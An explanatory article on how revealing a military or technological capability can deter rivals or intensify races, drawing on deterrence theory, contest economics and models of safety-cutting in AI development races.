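# When revealing a capability makes a rival race harder instead of holding back

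## What it means to reveal a capability, to deter and to provoke a race

States and companies that compete in arms or technology learn about one another largely from events such as weapons tests, rocket launches, product releases, announcements and leaked documents. A capability revelation is any event from which a rival learns what a state or company can do. Governments have often staged such events hoping that rivals would hold back, and sometimes rivals did. But rivals built faster after some of the best-known revelations, such as Britain's launch of the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906 and the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957.

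One event may push two governments in opposite directions. In *Force Posture and Dissuasion*, the American defence analyst Elaine Bunn (2004) considered how other states might read the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One government might conclude that seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons had become too dangerous, and some observers explain Libya's decision to abandon its weapons programmes that way. Another might conclude that only such weapons could spare it Saddam Hussein's fate, which is how some observers explain North Korea's determination to have them. Bunn left both explanations open, since nobody may ever know how much the invasion influenced Libya's leader.

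### How a rival finds out

States sometimes reveal capabilities deliberately. The US Air Force sponsored work on this practice in the 1980s, including a RAND report by Lewis (1989), *Getting More Deterrence out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, treats it as a series of choices about what to show, how and when, and what to keep hidden and for how long. One of the case studies is the American B-2 stealth bomber. Green and Long write in *Conceal or Reveal* that a state that signals a secret capability gains politically but risks making the capability less useful in war. They expect states to signal more readily when the capability can be duplicated and when the adversary may have trouble finding countermeasures.

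Other revelations are by-products. A company that releases a product to win users also shows foreign governments what it can do, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek did with its R1 language model in 2025. Much military signalling is also a by-product. Bunn observes that governments size, base and use their forces mainly for reasons other than signalling, but rivals draw conclusions anyway. Sometimes a rival discovers a capability against the owner's wishes, through a leak or spying, as when American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962.

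How a capability is revealed affects what else the rival learns. The rival knows that a staged demonstration was deliberate and may suspect exaggeration. If the rival's own spies discover the capability, it is harder to dismiss as staged, but the rival also learns that the owner was hiding something. A commercial release may come with no government message, and it may have been nobody's job to consider how a foreign ministry would interpret it.

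### Deterring an attack and dissuading a rival from building

Deterrence means keeping a rival from an act, such as an attack, by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis splits the expected punishment into its perceived harm, C, and the perceived probability that the other side will inflict it, p. Deterrence holds while p × C is greater than V, the rival's expected gain from acting. A test or a launch mainly affects the rival's estimate of C. It reveals much less about p, which depends on the owner's willingness to use what it has. Jervis thought that deterrence probably fails more often because credibility is misjudged than because harm is.

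All of these quantities are perceptions held by the rival, or by whatever other party a government hopes to influence. In 1907 and 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese. British officials concluded instead that the United States needed a warning.

Dissuasion comes earlier than deterrence and means persuading a rival not to compete in building a capability at all. Krepinevich (2006), in *Dissuasion Strategy*, a study for the Pentagon, calls it "pre-deterrence": the dissuading state tries to raise the expected cost of developing a weapon, or lower the expected benefit, before the rival has it. In Krepinevich's reading of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States dissuaded the Soviet Union from building up its missile force on the island and deterred it from using the launchers that already worked.

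A display of capability can deter a rival from attacking and still prompt it to build more weapons. Cold War nuclear doctrine assumed this. *Deterrence and the Arms Race* (Kugler, Organski and Fox, 1980) sets out the doctrine's logic: each side fears the other's arsenal and adds to its own in response, which keeps restoring the balance, and neither side dares to strike. Alain Enthoven, an aide to US defence secretary Robert McNamara, called this the "action-reaction" phenomenon and expected that any American effort to limit the damage of a Soviet strike would press the Soviets to strengthen their forces. On this account, the race is part of how deterrence works, because the fear that keeps a rival from attacking also makes it build.

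A wide lead does not guarantee deterrence either. Kugler and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and that China attacked American forces in Korea in 1950, when it had no nuclear weapons.

Dissuasion may also work on one part of a rival's programme and backfire on another. Bunn supposed that a very large American arsenal might convince China both that it could never match the United States in numbers and that it needed more missiles, and mobile ones, to be sure that some would survive an attack. If the United States closed off the missile route, China might turn to attacks on satellites or computer networks, which the United States could find worse.

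### The security dilemma

A state that wants only to be safe can still frighten its neighbours. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave what is now the standard explanation, which is that the steps one side takes for its own safety often make the other side less safe. States have few measures like the bars a householder puts on windows, which protect the house without threatening the neighbours. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy that large also threatened every country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off.

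Jervis analysed the problem with simple games in which each side either cooperates (here, holds back from arming) or defects (arms). In the Stag Hunt, both sides like mutual restraint best, then arming alone, then an arms race, and finally holding back while the other side arms. Jervis gave only the rankings, but suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. A state then expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one half. Now suppose a revelation shows that falling behind would be ruinous, so that the worst outcome is worth −5 instead of 1. The required chance rises to seven in eight. These invented numbers illustrate Jervis's point that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. Each side now needs more trust in the other to hold back, even though neither has become more hostile.

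How much a country stands to lose by falling behind is partly a matter of opinion. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

The ranking of outcomes can also differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side prefers arming alone even to mutual restraint, so if the game is played only once, each will arm regardless of what it expects the other to do. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a side that expects its opponent to stand firm does best to give way. News that a rival has armed and means to stay armed is therefore a reason to arm in the Stag Hunt but a reason to yield in Chicken, which partly explains why revealing a capability can have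 opposite effects. Chicken suits deterrence in a crisis because a nuclear war is plausibly worse for both sides than backing down. It fits dissuasion poorly because governments seldom see an arms race, though expensive, as worse than being left behind.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis had already contrasted two accounts of conflict in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both sides arm because each fears the other's defensive steps. In the deterrence model, conflict occurs because a hostile side meets too little resistance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout based on the book, lists the mistakes that lead to conflict in each model. The last row below applies them to the display of a new capability.

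| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's main motive | Safety | Expansion |
| The mistake | Threatening or punishing the rival in the belief that it will behave better | Making concessions in the same belief |
| The rival's response | Fear or anger, wider aims, more readiness to use force | New demands, and disbelief when a real warning comes |
| General advice | Conciliate | Stand firm |
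| Advice on showing strength | Show little, and take care over how it looks | Show it early and plainly |

A failure of empathy keeps a spiral going. A government that knows its intentions are peaceful assumes that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's alarm as evidence of guilt. Jervis recounts that during the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson responded to the idea that the alliance might threaten anyone by citing the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty would itself prove that the Soviet Union had aggressive plans.

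The opposite error also occurs. British leaders in the 1930s took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Jervis judged their policy well designed for a Germany content with the existing order, but one that "helped destroy Europe" when applied to the actual Germany.

The right advice therefore depends on the rival, above all on whether it has large aims beyond those it declares. MIT OpenCourseWare adds that it also matters whether the rival sees itself as an aggressor. One that does will take a concession for weakness, but an aggressor that has convinced itself that it was wronged may react to firmness much as an innocent state would, so firmness is safest against an aggressor that sees itself as one.

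In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Charles Glaser (1992) found the two models too narrow. He noted that the deterrence model adds assumptions to general deterrence theory, including that the adversary is highly expansionist and knows that the defender is not. The most important case missing from the models, in his view, is a rival that is both greedy and insecure. A show of strength may keep such a state from acting on its greed but also make it more insecure, so neither column of the table is an adequate guide.

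Spencer-Churchill (2021) continues the argument over China in *Embrace the Arms Race in Asia*. He contends that arms races do not cause wars, that every war after an arms build-up came from the weakness of the side attacked, and that American restraint would tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan. Spiral theorists' favourite example is the First World War, but he cites historians who blame it on German militarism. Glaser had already answered this objection, arguing that evidence that Germany wanted war refutes the spiral model only if it also shows that insecurity was not the reason. Spencer-Churchill's case is also about deterring an attack. Even if he is right that a stronger American fleet would prevent a war, the fleet could still prompt China to build more ships.

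### Recognising race escalation

Race escalation is a rise in a rival's spending, speed, risk-taking or restrictions that the revelation helped to cause. Spending is the best documented of these. Lewis Richardson, who pioneered the mathematical study of arms races, described a state's rate of arming with an equation usually written dx/dt = ky − ax + g. Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, k measures how strongly the first side reacts to the second, a measures how much the cost of its own arms slows further arming, and g represents old grievances. A revelation suddenly raises the first side's estimate of y, and if k is large, x climbs faster. Kugler and colleagues compared this with an incremental explanation, in which ministries and armed services bargain over a defence budget that ends up slightly larger than last year's. In that case k is close to zero. Most budgets probably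 reflect both processes, so the researchers asked how much each contributes.

A rival may bring forward a launch date or put its best engineers on one project without spending more that year, so budgets can be an incomplete measure of its response. Comparing its schedules from before and after the revelation helps show whether its pace changed. Risk-taking appears in skipped tests and shortened safety reviews, which those responsible rarely disclose. Restrictions such as export bans also count, because a state can compete by slowing the other side down. They are public and have exact dates, though officials may have drafted them long before the event they cite.

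That last difficulty affects every measure. A revelation caused an escalation only if the rival would have done less without it, and nobody can observe what it would have done. Bunn noted in 2004 that China had long been modernising its nuclear forces and might be on a "steady, predetermined buildup" whatever the United States did about missile defence. Officials' explanations are weak evidence. Jervis writes in *Psychology and Security* that states always justify their arms by pointing to what others are building, but they "may be reacting more to themselves than to others", and leaders do not always know when they are rationalising. Plans and budgets that predate the revelation are better evidence. If the rival then spent more than it had planned, or moved sooner, the revelation is a plausible cause of that difference, though not of the whole programme.

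Well-known cases also make escalation look more common than it is. People remember Sputnik because so much followed it, while tests that rivals noted and ignored drop out of the literature. Restraint is easy to misread. Kugler and colleagues call the temptation to credit fear of retaliation "irresistible" when one nuclear power stops short of a clash with another, but that power may never have intended to go further. Successful dissuasion is even harder to find, because its result is a weapon that nobody built. Histories of arms races mostly start with the race and look back for its cause. An accurate count would have to start with a list of tests, launches and leaks and trace what followed each one.

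## When a rival's strength calls forth more effort and when it calls forth less

A state may change its spending after a rival reveals a capability, even if it feels no more threatened, because it now has a better idea of what its effort can achieve. Economists study this with models of contests in which every competitor spends effort but only the winner gets the prize. They developed much of the theory for firms racing to a patent. It fits states less well, but it explains why the gap between two competitors matters so much and why the same news can lead one to try harder and another to give up.

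### The best reply to an opponent's effort

Suppose that a state spends x, its opponent spends y, and the state wins a prize worth V with probability x/(x + y), as if each side had bought lottery tickets. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this rule in 1980, and Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, uses it as a building block for longer contests. If each unit of effort costs c, the state expects to gain Vx/(x + y) − cx. A little more effort raises its chance of winning at the rate y/(x + y)². It should keep adding effort until that improvement, multiplied by V, just covers the cost:

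Vy/(x + y)² = c, and therefore x = √(Vy/c) − y

The slope of this best reply is ½√(V/(cy)) − 1. The reply therefore rises with y until y = V/(4c), then falls, reaching zero at y = V/c. At the peak, both sides spend the same amount. With V = 100 and c = 1, the replies are as follows.

| Opponent's effort y | Best reply x | State's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
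| 49 | 21 | 30% |
| 81 | 9 | 10% |

A modest effort already wins most of the time against a weak opponent, so further effort adds little. When the opponent puts in 81 units of effort, even the first unit in response raises the chance of winning by only about 1.2 percentage points, barely more than the one point needed to make it worthwhile.

A revelation changes the state's estimate of y, so its effect depends on what the state believed before. A state that estimated its opponent's y at 9 and learns that it is 25 raises its effort from 21 to 25. If it estimated 25 and learns that y is 81, it cuts its effort from 25 to 9. If it estimated 9 and learns that y is 49, its effort stays at 21, although its chance of winning is 30% rather than the 70% it had assumed.

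As long as V and c stay the same, learning y cannot raise the state's best reply above 25. A much larger increase requires some other change, most obviously in the value of winning. If the state discovers that its opponent has invested 49 and also comes to think the prize is worth 196, its best reply is 49, more than twice the figure in the table. An opponent's investment can itself be evidence that the prize is valuable. *Fighting for Lemons* models contests in which competitors have private estimates of a common prize. Losing an early battle suggests that the rival's estimate is high, which can offset the discouraging effect of falling behind. A demonstration may also make effort look more worthwhile by proving that a technology works.

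These replies hold the opponent's effort fixed. If both sides adjust and their costs are equal, each settles at an effort of 25. If one side's costs are three times the other's, the stronger side settles at about 19 and the weaker at about 6, so the total falls from 50 to 25. Economists call it the discouragement effect when a competitor cuts its effort against a rival that is far ahead. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, find that the effect has "no robust theoretical foundation" in one-shot contests, and that in one class of widely used models, inequality between the competitors can either raise or lower their total effort.

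### Races with several stages

The case for discouragement is stronger when a contest has several stages, because a competitor that has fallen behind must spend effort catching up before it can take the lead. Konrad shows this with a race in which each stage is a Tullock lottery and the first side to win a set number of stages wins the race. The table below applies the lottery formula to a final prize of 100. "At stake" means how much more winning the next stage is worth to that side than losing it.

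| Position | At stake in the next stage | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Level, each needs two more wins | 66 each | 16 each |
| Leader needs one win, follower two | 75 for the leader, 25 for the follower | 14 and 5 |
| Level, each needs one more win | 100 each | 25 each |

The follower has only 25 at stake because winning the stage would just bring it level, and the fight from there would take so much effort that being level is worth no more than that. The leader could win the whole prize by taking this stage. This difference also explains why both sides already fight hard when each still needs two wins. Whoever takes the next stage will then face a discouraged opponent, so much of the final prize is already at stake.

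Models that add other features of research mostly give the same result. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), progress depends partly on luck, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) splits the work into research and development and finds that both firms speed up if the follower draws level, because the former leader now has more to lose and the former follower has more to win. In the paper's simulations, a firm never increased its effort when it first fell behind, though Grossman and Shapiro could construct examples in which it did.

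A small lead may even end the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms that learn at the same fixed rate, one of which started slightly earlier. Both would lose money if both stayed in until the discovery. As experience builds up, the leader is the first to reach the point at which continuing is profitable whatever the other does, so the follower would eventually have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start, even if its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's. It quits because it has no way to leapfrog, the economists' term for a follower becoming the favourite. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) likewise found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival.

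Fudenberg and colleagues then let the follower overtake. In one version of their model, a firm can take no step, one step or two steps towards the finish in each round. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, and each firm sees the other's effort only after the round is over. In the later part of the race, firms that are level both take two steps. A firm two or more steps behind quits, and the leader slows to one step a round. When the gap is a single step, each firm has reason to be unpredictable. If the follower knew that the leader would take one step, it would take two and draw level, but if it knew that the leader would take two, it would quit, and the leader would have taken the second step for nothing.

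Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 4, and the leader is one step from the end while the follower is two steps away. In equilibrium, the follower quits with probability 0.7 and otherwise sprints, while the leader takes the slow pace with probability 0.4.

The follower stays in this race because each firm sees the other's effort only after a delay. Halving the delay halves the largest gap at which the follower still competes, and as the delay shrinks towards zero, the firms compete only when they are exactly level. Luck in the early stages can also keep a follower in the race. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in the contest by making risky moves. A state that has fallen behind may therefore take more risk instead of spending more, and some of that risk may come from neglecting safety.

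### Narrow leads, wide leads and surprises

These models predict that if a state believes it is hopelessly behind and a test shows that its opponent leads by only one step, the state has reason to start competing again, and the opponent has reason to speed up in response. A leader with a narrow lead would therefore do better not to reveal it, unless its rivals already think the lead is even narrower.

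Showing a wide lead should make the follower slow down or quit, but only if the follower sees no way to overtake. The size of the lead alone is a poor guide to whether it will see one. A state with a large fleet or stock of computing hardware may still be easy to overtake if a new design would make much of that stock irrelevant. A lead of a few months may be decisive if every competitor must follow the same steps at the same speed. A government that wants its display to discourage a rival therefore has to convince the rival that it is ahead and will stay ahead.

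A leader reacts most sharply when it learns that a laggard is closer than it believed. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a leader two steps ahead saves money by taking one step at a time, but it should sprint if it learns that the gap has closed. The laggard therefore has a reason to hide its progress until it has drawn level, since it can catch up most cheaply while the leader is still moving slowly. This reverses the usual advice on deterrence, which is that the weaker side gains by looking stronger than it is.

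In the same model, a larger prize makes this worse. A follower one step behind becomes more likely to fight, and level firms can sprint for longer, though a follower two or more steps behind still stays out of the race.

### Where states differ from firms racing for a patent

All these results assume that coming second is worth little. That is reasonable for a patent if, as Grossman and Shapiro note, rivals cannot invent their way around it. But a weapon may be valuable to a country that comes second if enough of its force would survive an attack. Suppose such a force costs 30 in the first example and the state values it for its own sake. Against an opponent at 81, the state will spend 30 instead of the 9 given by the formula. That would explain the mixed response Bunn thought possible from China, which might give up on matching American numbers but still build more missiles.

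Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested part of this reasoning in the laboratory. When they lowered the profit that two firms earn if their technology is equally good, firms that were level invested more, presumably to escape parity, and firms that were behind invested less. This implies that laggards try harder when the reward for drawing level is larger. Parity is often valuable in military competition, where a state may want only to avoid being at another's mercy.

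Military and technological rivalries also usually lack the clear finish line of a patent race, and the state that leads this year may trail in ten years. Aghion and colleagues found that lower rewards for parity discouraged laggards most when the time horizon was short. A state that expects the competition to last for decades has more time to recover from a bad position and so less reason to give up. If its leaders believe that some threshold will decide the competition permanently, the patent models apply more closely. A narrow gap is then more dangerous, but a wide one may well end the race.

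The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker that bears the full cost of its effort. In a government, the service or ministry that pushes for a programme pays only part of the cost. If the people deciding bear half of it, c in the first example falls from 1 to 0.5, and the best reply to an opponent at 49 rises from 21 to 50. They may also value different prizes than the country does. Konrad notes that discouragement weakens when competitors value winning single battles, as a tennis player may prefer losing a final by three sets to two over losing by three to nil. Similarly, an agency that gains money and standing from every successful test can have good reason to continue a race its country cannot win.

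### What people do when they can see the score

Experiments support the main pattern, but followers give up less readily than the theory predicts. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people run 470 two-player races based on the model of Fudenberg and colleagues. Players needed 16 points to win a prize of 20 units, and in each round they could invest 0, 1 or 2 points at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. Some races started level and others with a gap of two or four points. Players who were level in a given round invested about 1.7 points on average, leaders about 1.5 and followers about 0.9. Players who started ahead won roughly 95% of the time.

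Many followers who started two or more points behind kept investing, although in theory they should have quit at once. Both players received a bonus point whenever both invested, which gave followers a reason to continue, but inexperience also seems to have mattered. In sessions that began with long races, followers' average effort fell from 1.10 in the first half to 0.95 in the second. In sessions that began with short races, it fell from 0.97 to 0.59. Governments seldom run the same race ten times, so inexperienced players may be the better guide to how governments behave.

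An earlier experiment gave the theory less support. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and that neither side came to dominate as the gap widened. Sheremeta's *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018) reviews the wider literature and concludes that laboratory results mostly support the discouragement effect, although people commonly spend much more than the models predict. The models therefore predict the direction of changes in effort more reliably than the amount a competitor will spend.

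Those players always knew the score, but other researchers have compared contests with and without a public leaderboard, which is closer to the effect of a revelation. Their results conflict. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from data. They fitted a model to 57 large contests to estimate what would have happened if teams had seen only their own scores. By their estimate, the leaderboard raised the number of entries by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra entries came from stronger competitors, who stayed longer. Weaker ones appeared to quit sooner, though that estimate was imprecise.

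Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 small contests for 220 students, each with five invited players and a $50 gift card as the prize, and randomly gave half of the contests a leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard drew about 39 entries on average, and those without one drew about 8. But players without a leaderboard got no feedback, so some of the difference may come from players seeing their own scores rather than their rivals'.

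Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, found the opposite, that showing players the leading score reduced their effort. Their 96 students played in pairs for ten rounds. In each round a player could pay $1 for a random score, and the player with the higher best score won $10. Players always saw their own scores, but saw the leading score only when there was a leaderboard. Pairs bought an average of 7.54 scores with the leaderboard and 8.50 without it. The researchers had predicted a larger fall, from 8.36 to 6.34.

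In this experiment followers also tried harder than leaders. Halfway through the contest, when the leading score was modest, followers bought a new score 48% of the time and leaders 21%. Leaders had less reason to buy because each score was a fresh draw, so a leader who already had a good one gained little from another. In a patent race, by contrast, steps add up, and a leader's next step takes it closer to the finish. In the last round of the experiment, a follower should buy whenever the chance of beating the leading score is above 10%, but a leader should buy only if that chance is above about 45%. Rivals who search for a single breakthrough may therefore react to a revelation differently from rivals who build up a fleet or an industry year by year. Even so, a very high leading score discouraged both players in the experiment.

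Contest length may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Hudja and colleagues calculate that a leaderboard reduces effort when the contest is short, because a follower has few chances left to overtake, and increases it when the contest is long enough. Their players had ten chances each, while the students in the Kaggle experiment could submit ten entries a day for ten days. Lemus and Marshall also found that leaderboards encouraged more entries where the strong competitors' scores varied more and the lead changed more often. This fits the patent-race result that followers compete when they have a real chance of taking the lead.

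A rival's reaction may also depend on its own ability. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examined 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests that assigned competitors at random. Most contestants performed worse when they faced additional rivals, but the most skilled performed better. Similarly, revealing a capability may push the strongest rival states to try harder even if it persuades less capable ones to stay out of the competition.

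## How knowing the rival's position changes the care taken in a dangerous race

A firm that tries harder in a patent race risks only its own money. In some technological races, competitors gain ground fastest by skipping tests and precautions, and an accident could harm everyone, including states that stayed careful. Revealing a capability in such a race can change how much care competitors take as well as how much they spend. Whether knowing each other's position makes them more careful depends on how close they are, how much luck matters and whether they can respond to what they learn.

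### Capability, safety and enmity

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

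A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so skill matters more relative to cutting corners when μ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if μ is 1 and little if μ is 10.

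Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. With two teams, the results are as follows.

- **No information.** Neither team knows even its own capability, so each expects to win half the time. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount h, its chance of winning rises by h/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But the cut also costs it h/2, because half the time it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at s = μ/(2e), up to 1.
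- **Own capability only.** A team with capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e), up to 1. Strong teams expect to win and can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble.
- **Everyone's capability.** The leader's safety depends only on enmity and on its lead, Δ.

To derive the last result, suppose the leader chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as

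(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, and therefore s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard is then indifferent between letting the leader win, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and overtaking, which would mean cutting its own safety to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explanation, but without the algebra.

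### Whether ignorance is safer

In this model, revealing a team's capability can raise or lower the danger. Suppose μ is 2, enmity is 0.5 and the stronger team has a capability of 1.2. If that team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of 0.8. If both teams then learn that the weaker one has a capability of 1.0, the stronger team cuts its safety to 0.4, but if they learn that the weaker one has a capability of 0.5, the stronger team chooses total safety.

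Judging a general policy of openness requires averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table shows these averages for two teams, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Risk with no information | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
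| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Learning about a rival can make a team that already knows its own capability either safer or less safe. With enmity of 0.5, disclosure reduces the risk until μ reaches about 1.67 and increases it after that. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but the paper's abstract is too strong in stating that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that knowing more can also reduce the danger.

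The reason is that different pairs of teams are dangerous in each case. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner must be weak, so its rival must be weak too. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ². When teams know both capabilities, any closely matched pair is dangerous, however capable, and the chance of a close match falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Disclosure therefore helps most when capabilities are generally low, because it stops some weak teams from taking risks against rivals they cannot catch or need not fear.

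A government can hardly choose complete ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 came close to it, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A state whose own test has just succeeded is no longer in that position.

### When luck also decides the race

The leader in this model is certain to win, so even a tiny advantage is very valuable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption. A state that leads by d in performance (capability minus safety) wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

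When two states know they are equally capable, they take less care as decisiveness, m, rises past a threshold. A state that cuts its safety, s, by h raises its chance of winning by mh/4. Winning is worth e × s more than losing, where e is enmity, and the cut loses the state h/2 as before, so each chooses s = 2/(me), up to 1. With enmity of 0.9, both take full precautions as long as m is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20.

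Luck also removes an ambiguity in the earlier derivation. A laggard that is certain to lose can choose a recklessly low safety level without making itself worse off, and this may force the leader's safety below Δ/e. If luck gives the laggard a chance of winning, it has to consider the consequences it would face if it won with that safety level. As m grows, the leader's safety in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model approaches Δ/e.

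Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that states are always at least as safe when they know nothing as when they know only their own capability. Whether disclosing both capabilities then raises or lowers the danger depends on m. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, disclosure makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The figure of 6 applies only to that example. For the same values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% with or without disclosure once luck plays no part, so the harm from disclosure occurs at high but not extreme decisiveness. With a wider range of capabilities, it persists even without luck. (The article's condition for that case contains a cube where the formulas imply a square.)

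The effect of disclosure depends on how much luck decides the race, because disclosure creates danger mainly between close rivals, whose behaviour is the most sensitive to luck. When performance counts for less, a state that knows it is level with its rival gains much less from cutting corners and quickly becomes more careful. A weak state that knows only its own capability changes its behaviour more slowly, and luck sometimes lets it win. Disclosure would help by showing the weak state either that the race is hopeless or that its rival is no stronger.

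Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness suits the early years of a technology, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off, and that secrecy is safer near the end. They illustrate rising decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans were working fast and in secret. This fits the model, but the war was also spreading, which would have increased secrecy and haste anyway.

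South Africa is cited as an example of useful secrecy because it assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. The example is weak evidence because it is unclear which close rival would have cut corners if it had known about the weapons.

Both models also assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. Disasters can happen before anyone has won, as when anthrax from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed people. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, each state takes less care, because it bears the full burden of its precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. If both sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would have chosen if only the winner's precautions mattered, provided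 that it was not already taking full precautions.

A laggard's behavior may depend on how hostile it is as well as how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up with the leader, but an intensely hostile one may not.

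In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were trailing chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play the same game, an unsafe choice earned 2.0 or 2.4 in a round and a safe one 0.6 or 1.0, but unsafe choices made a company more likely to lose everything at the end. Only the company that took the risk bore it, so the experiment supports the prediction about laggards but does not test how people treat a disaster that everyone would share.

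### When losing control is worse than losing the race

In the models so far, a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory. Many writers on AI reject that assumption. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may lead to war, and humanity may lose control of systems far more intelligent than people. If losing control would be bad enough, racing may not be a country's best choice even if it cares only about its own interests.

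*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes that case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. Supporters of racing see a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country should race whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes catastrophes more likely for the winner too, and that the winner may not gain the power to dominate everyone else. They concede that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, so their conclusion also depends on their claims that no rival is certain to race and that a country can influence what its rival decides.

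*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the situation as a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the Stag Hunt. In its example, American officials think that building superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of losing control of it. They see a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and they consider that as bad as losing control themselves, whether China loses control or gains a decisive military advantage. Building is then the smaller risk, but holding back would be if they put the chance that China will build it below 10%. News of Chinese progress could raise their estimate above 10% even if China's intentions had not changed.

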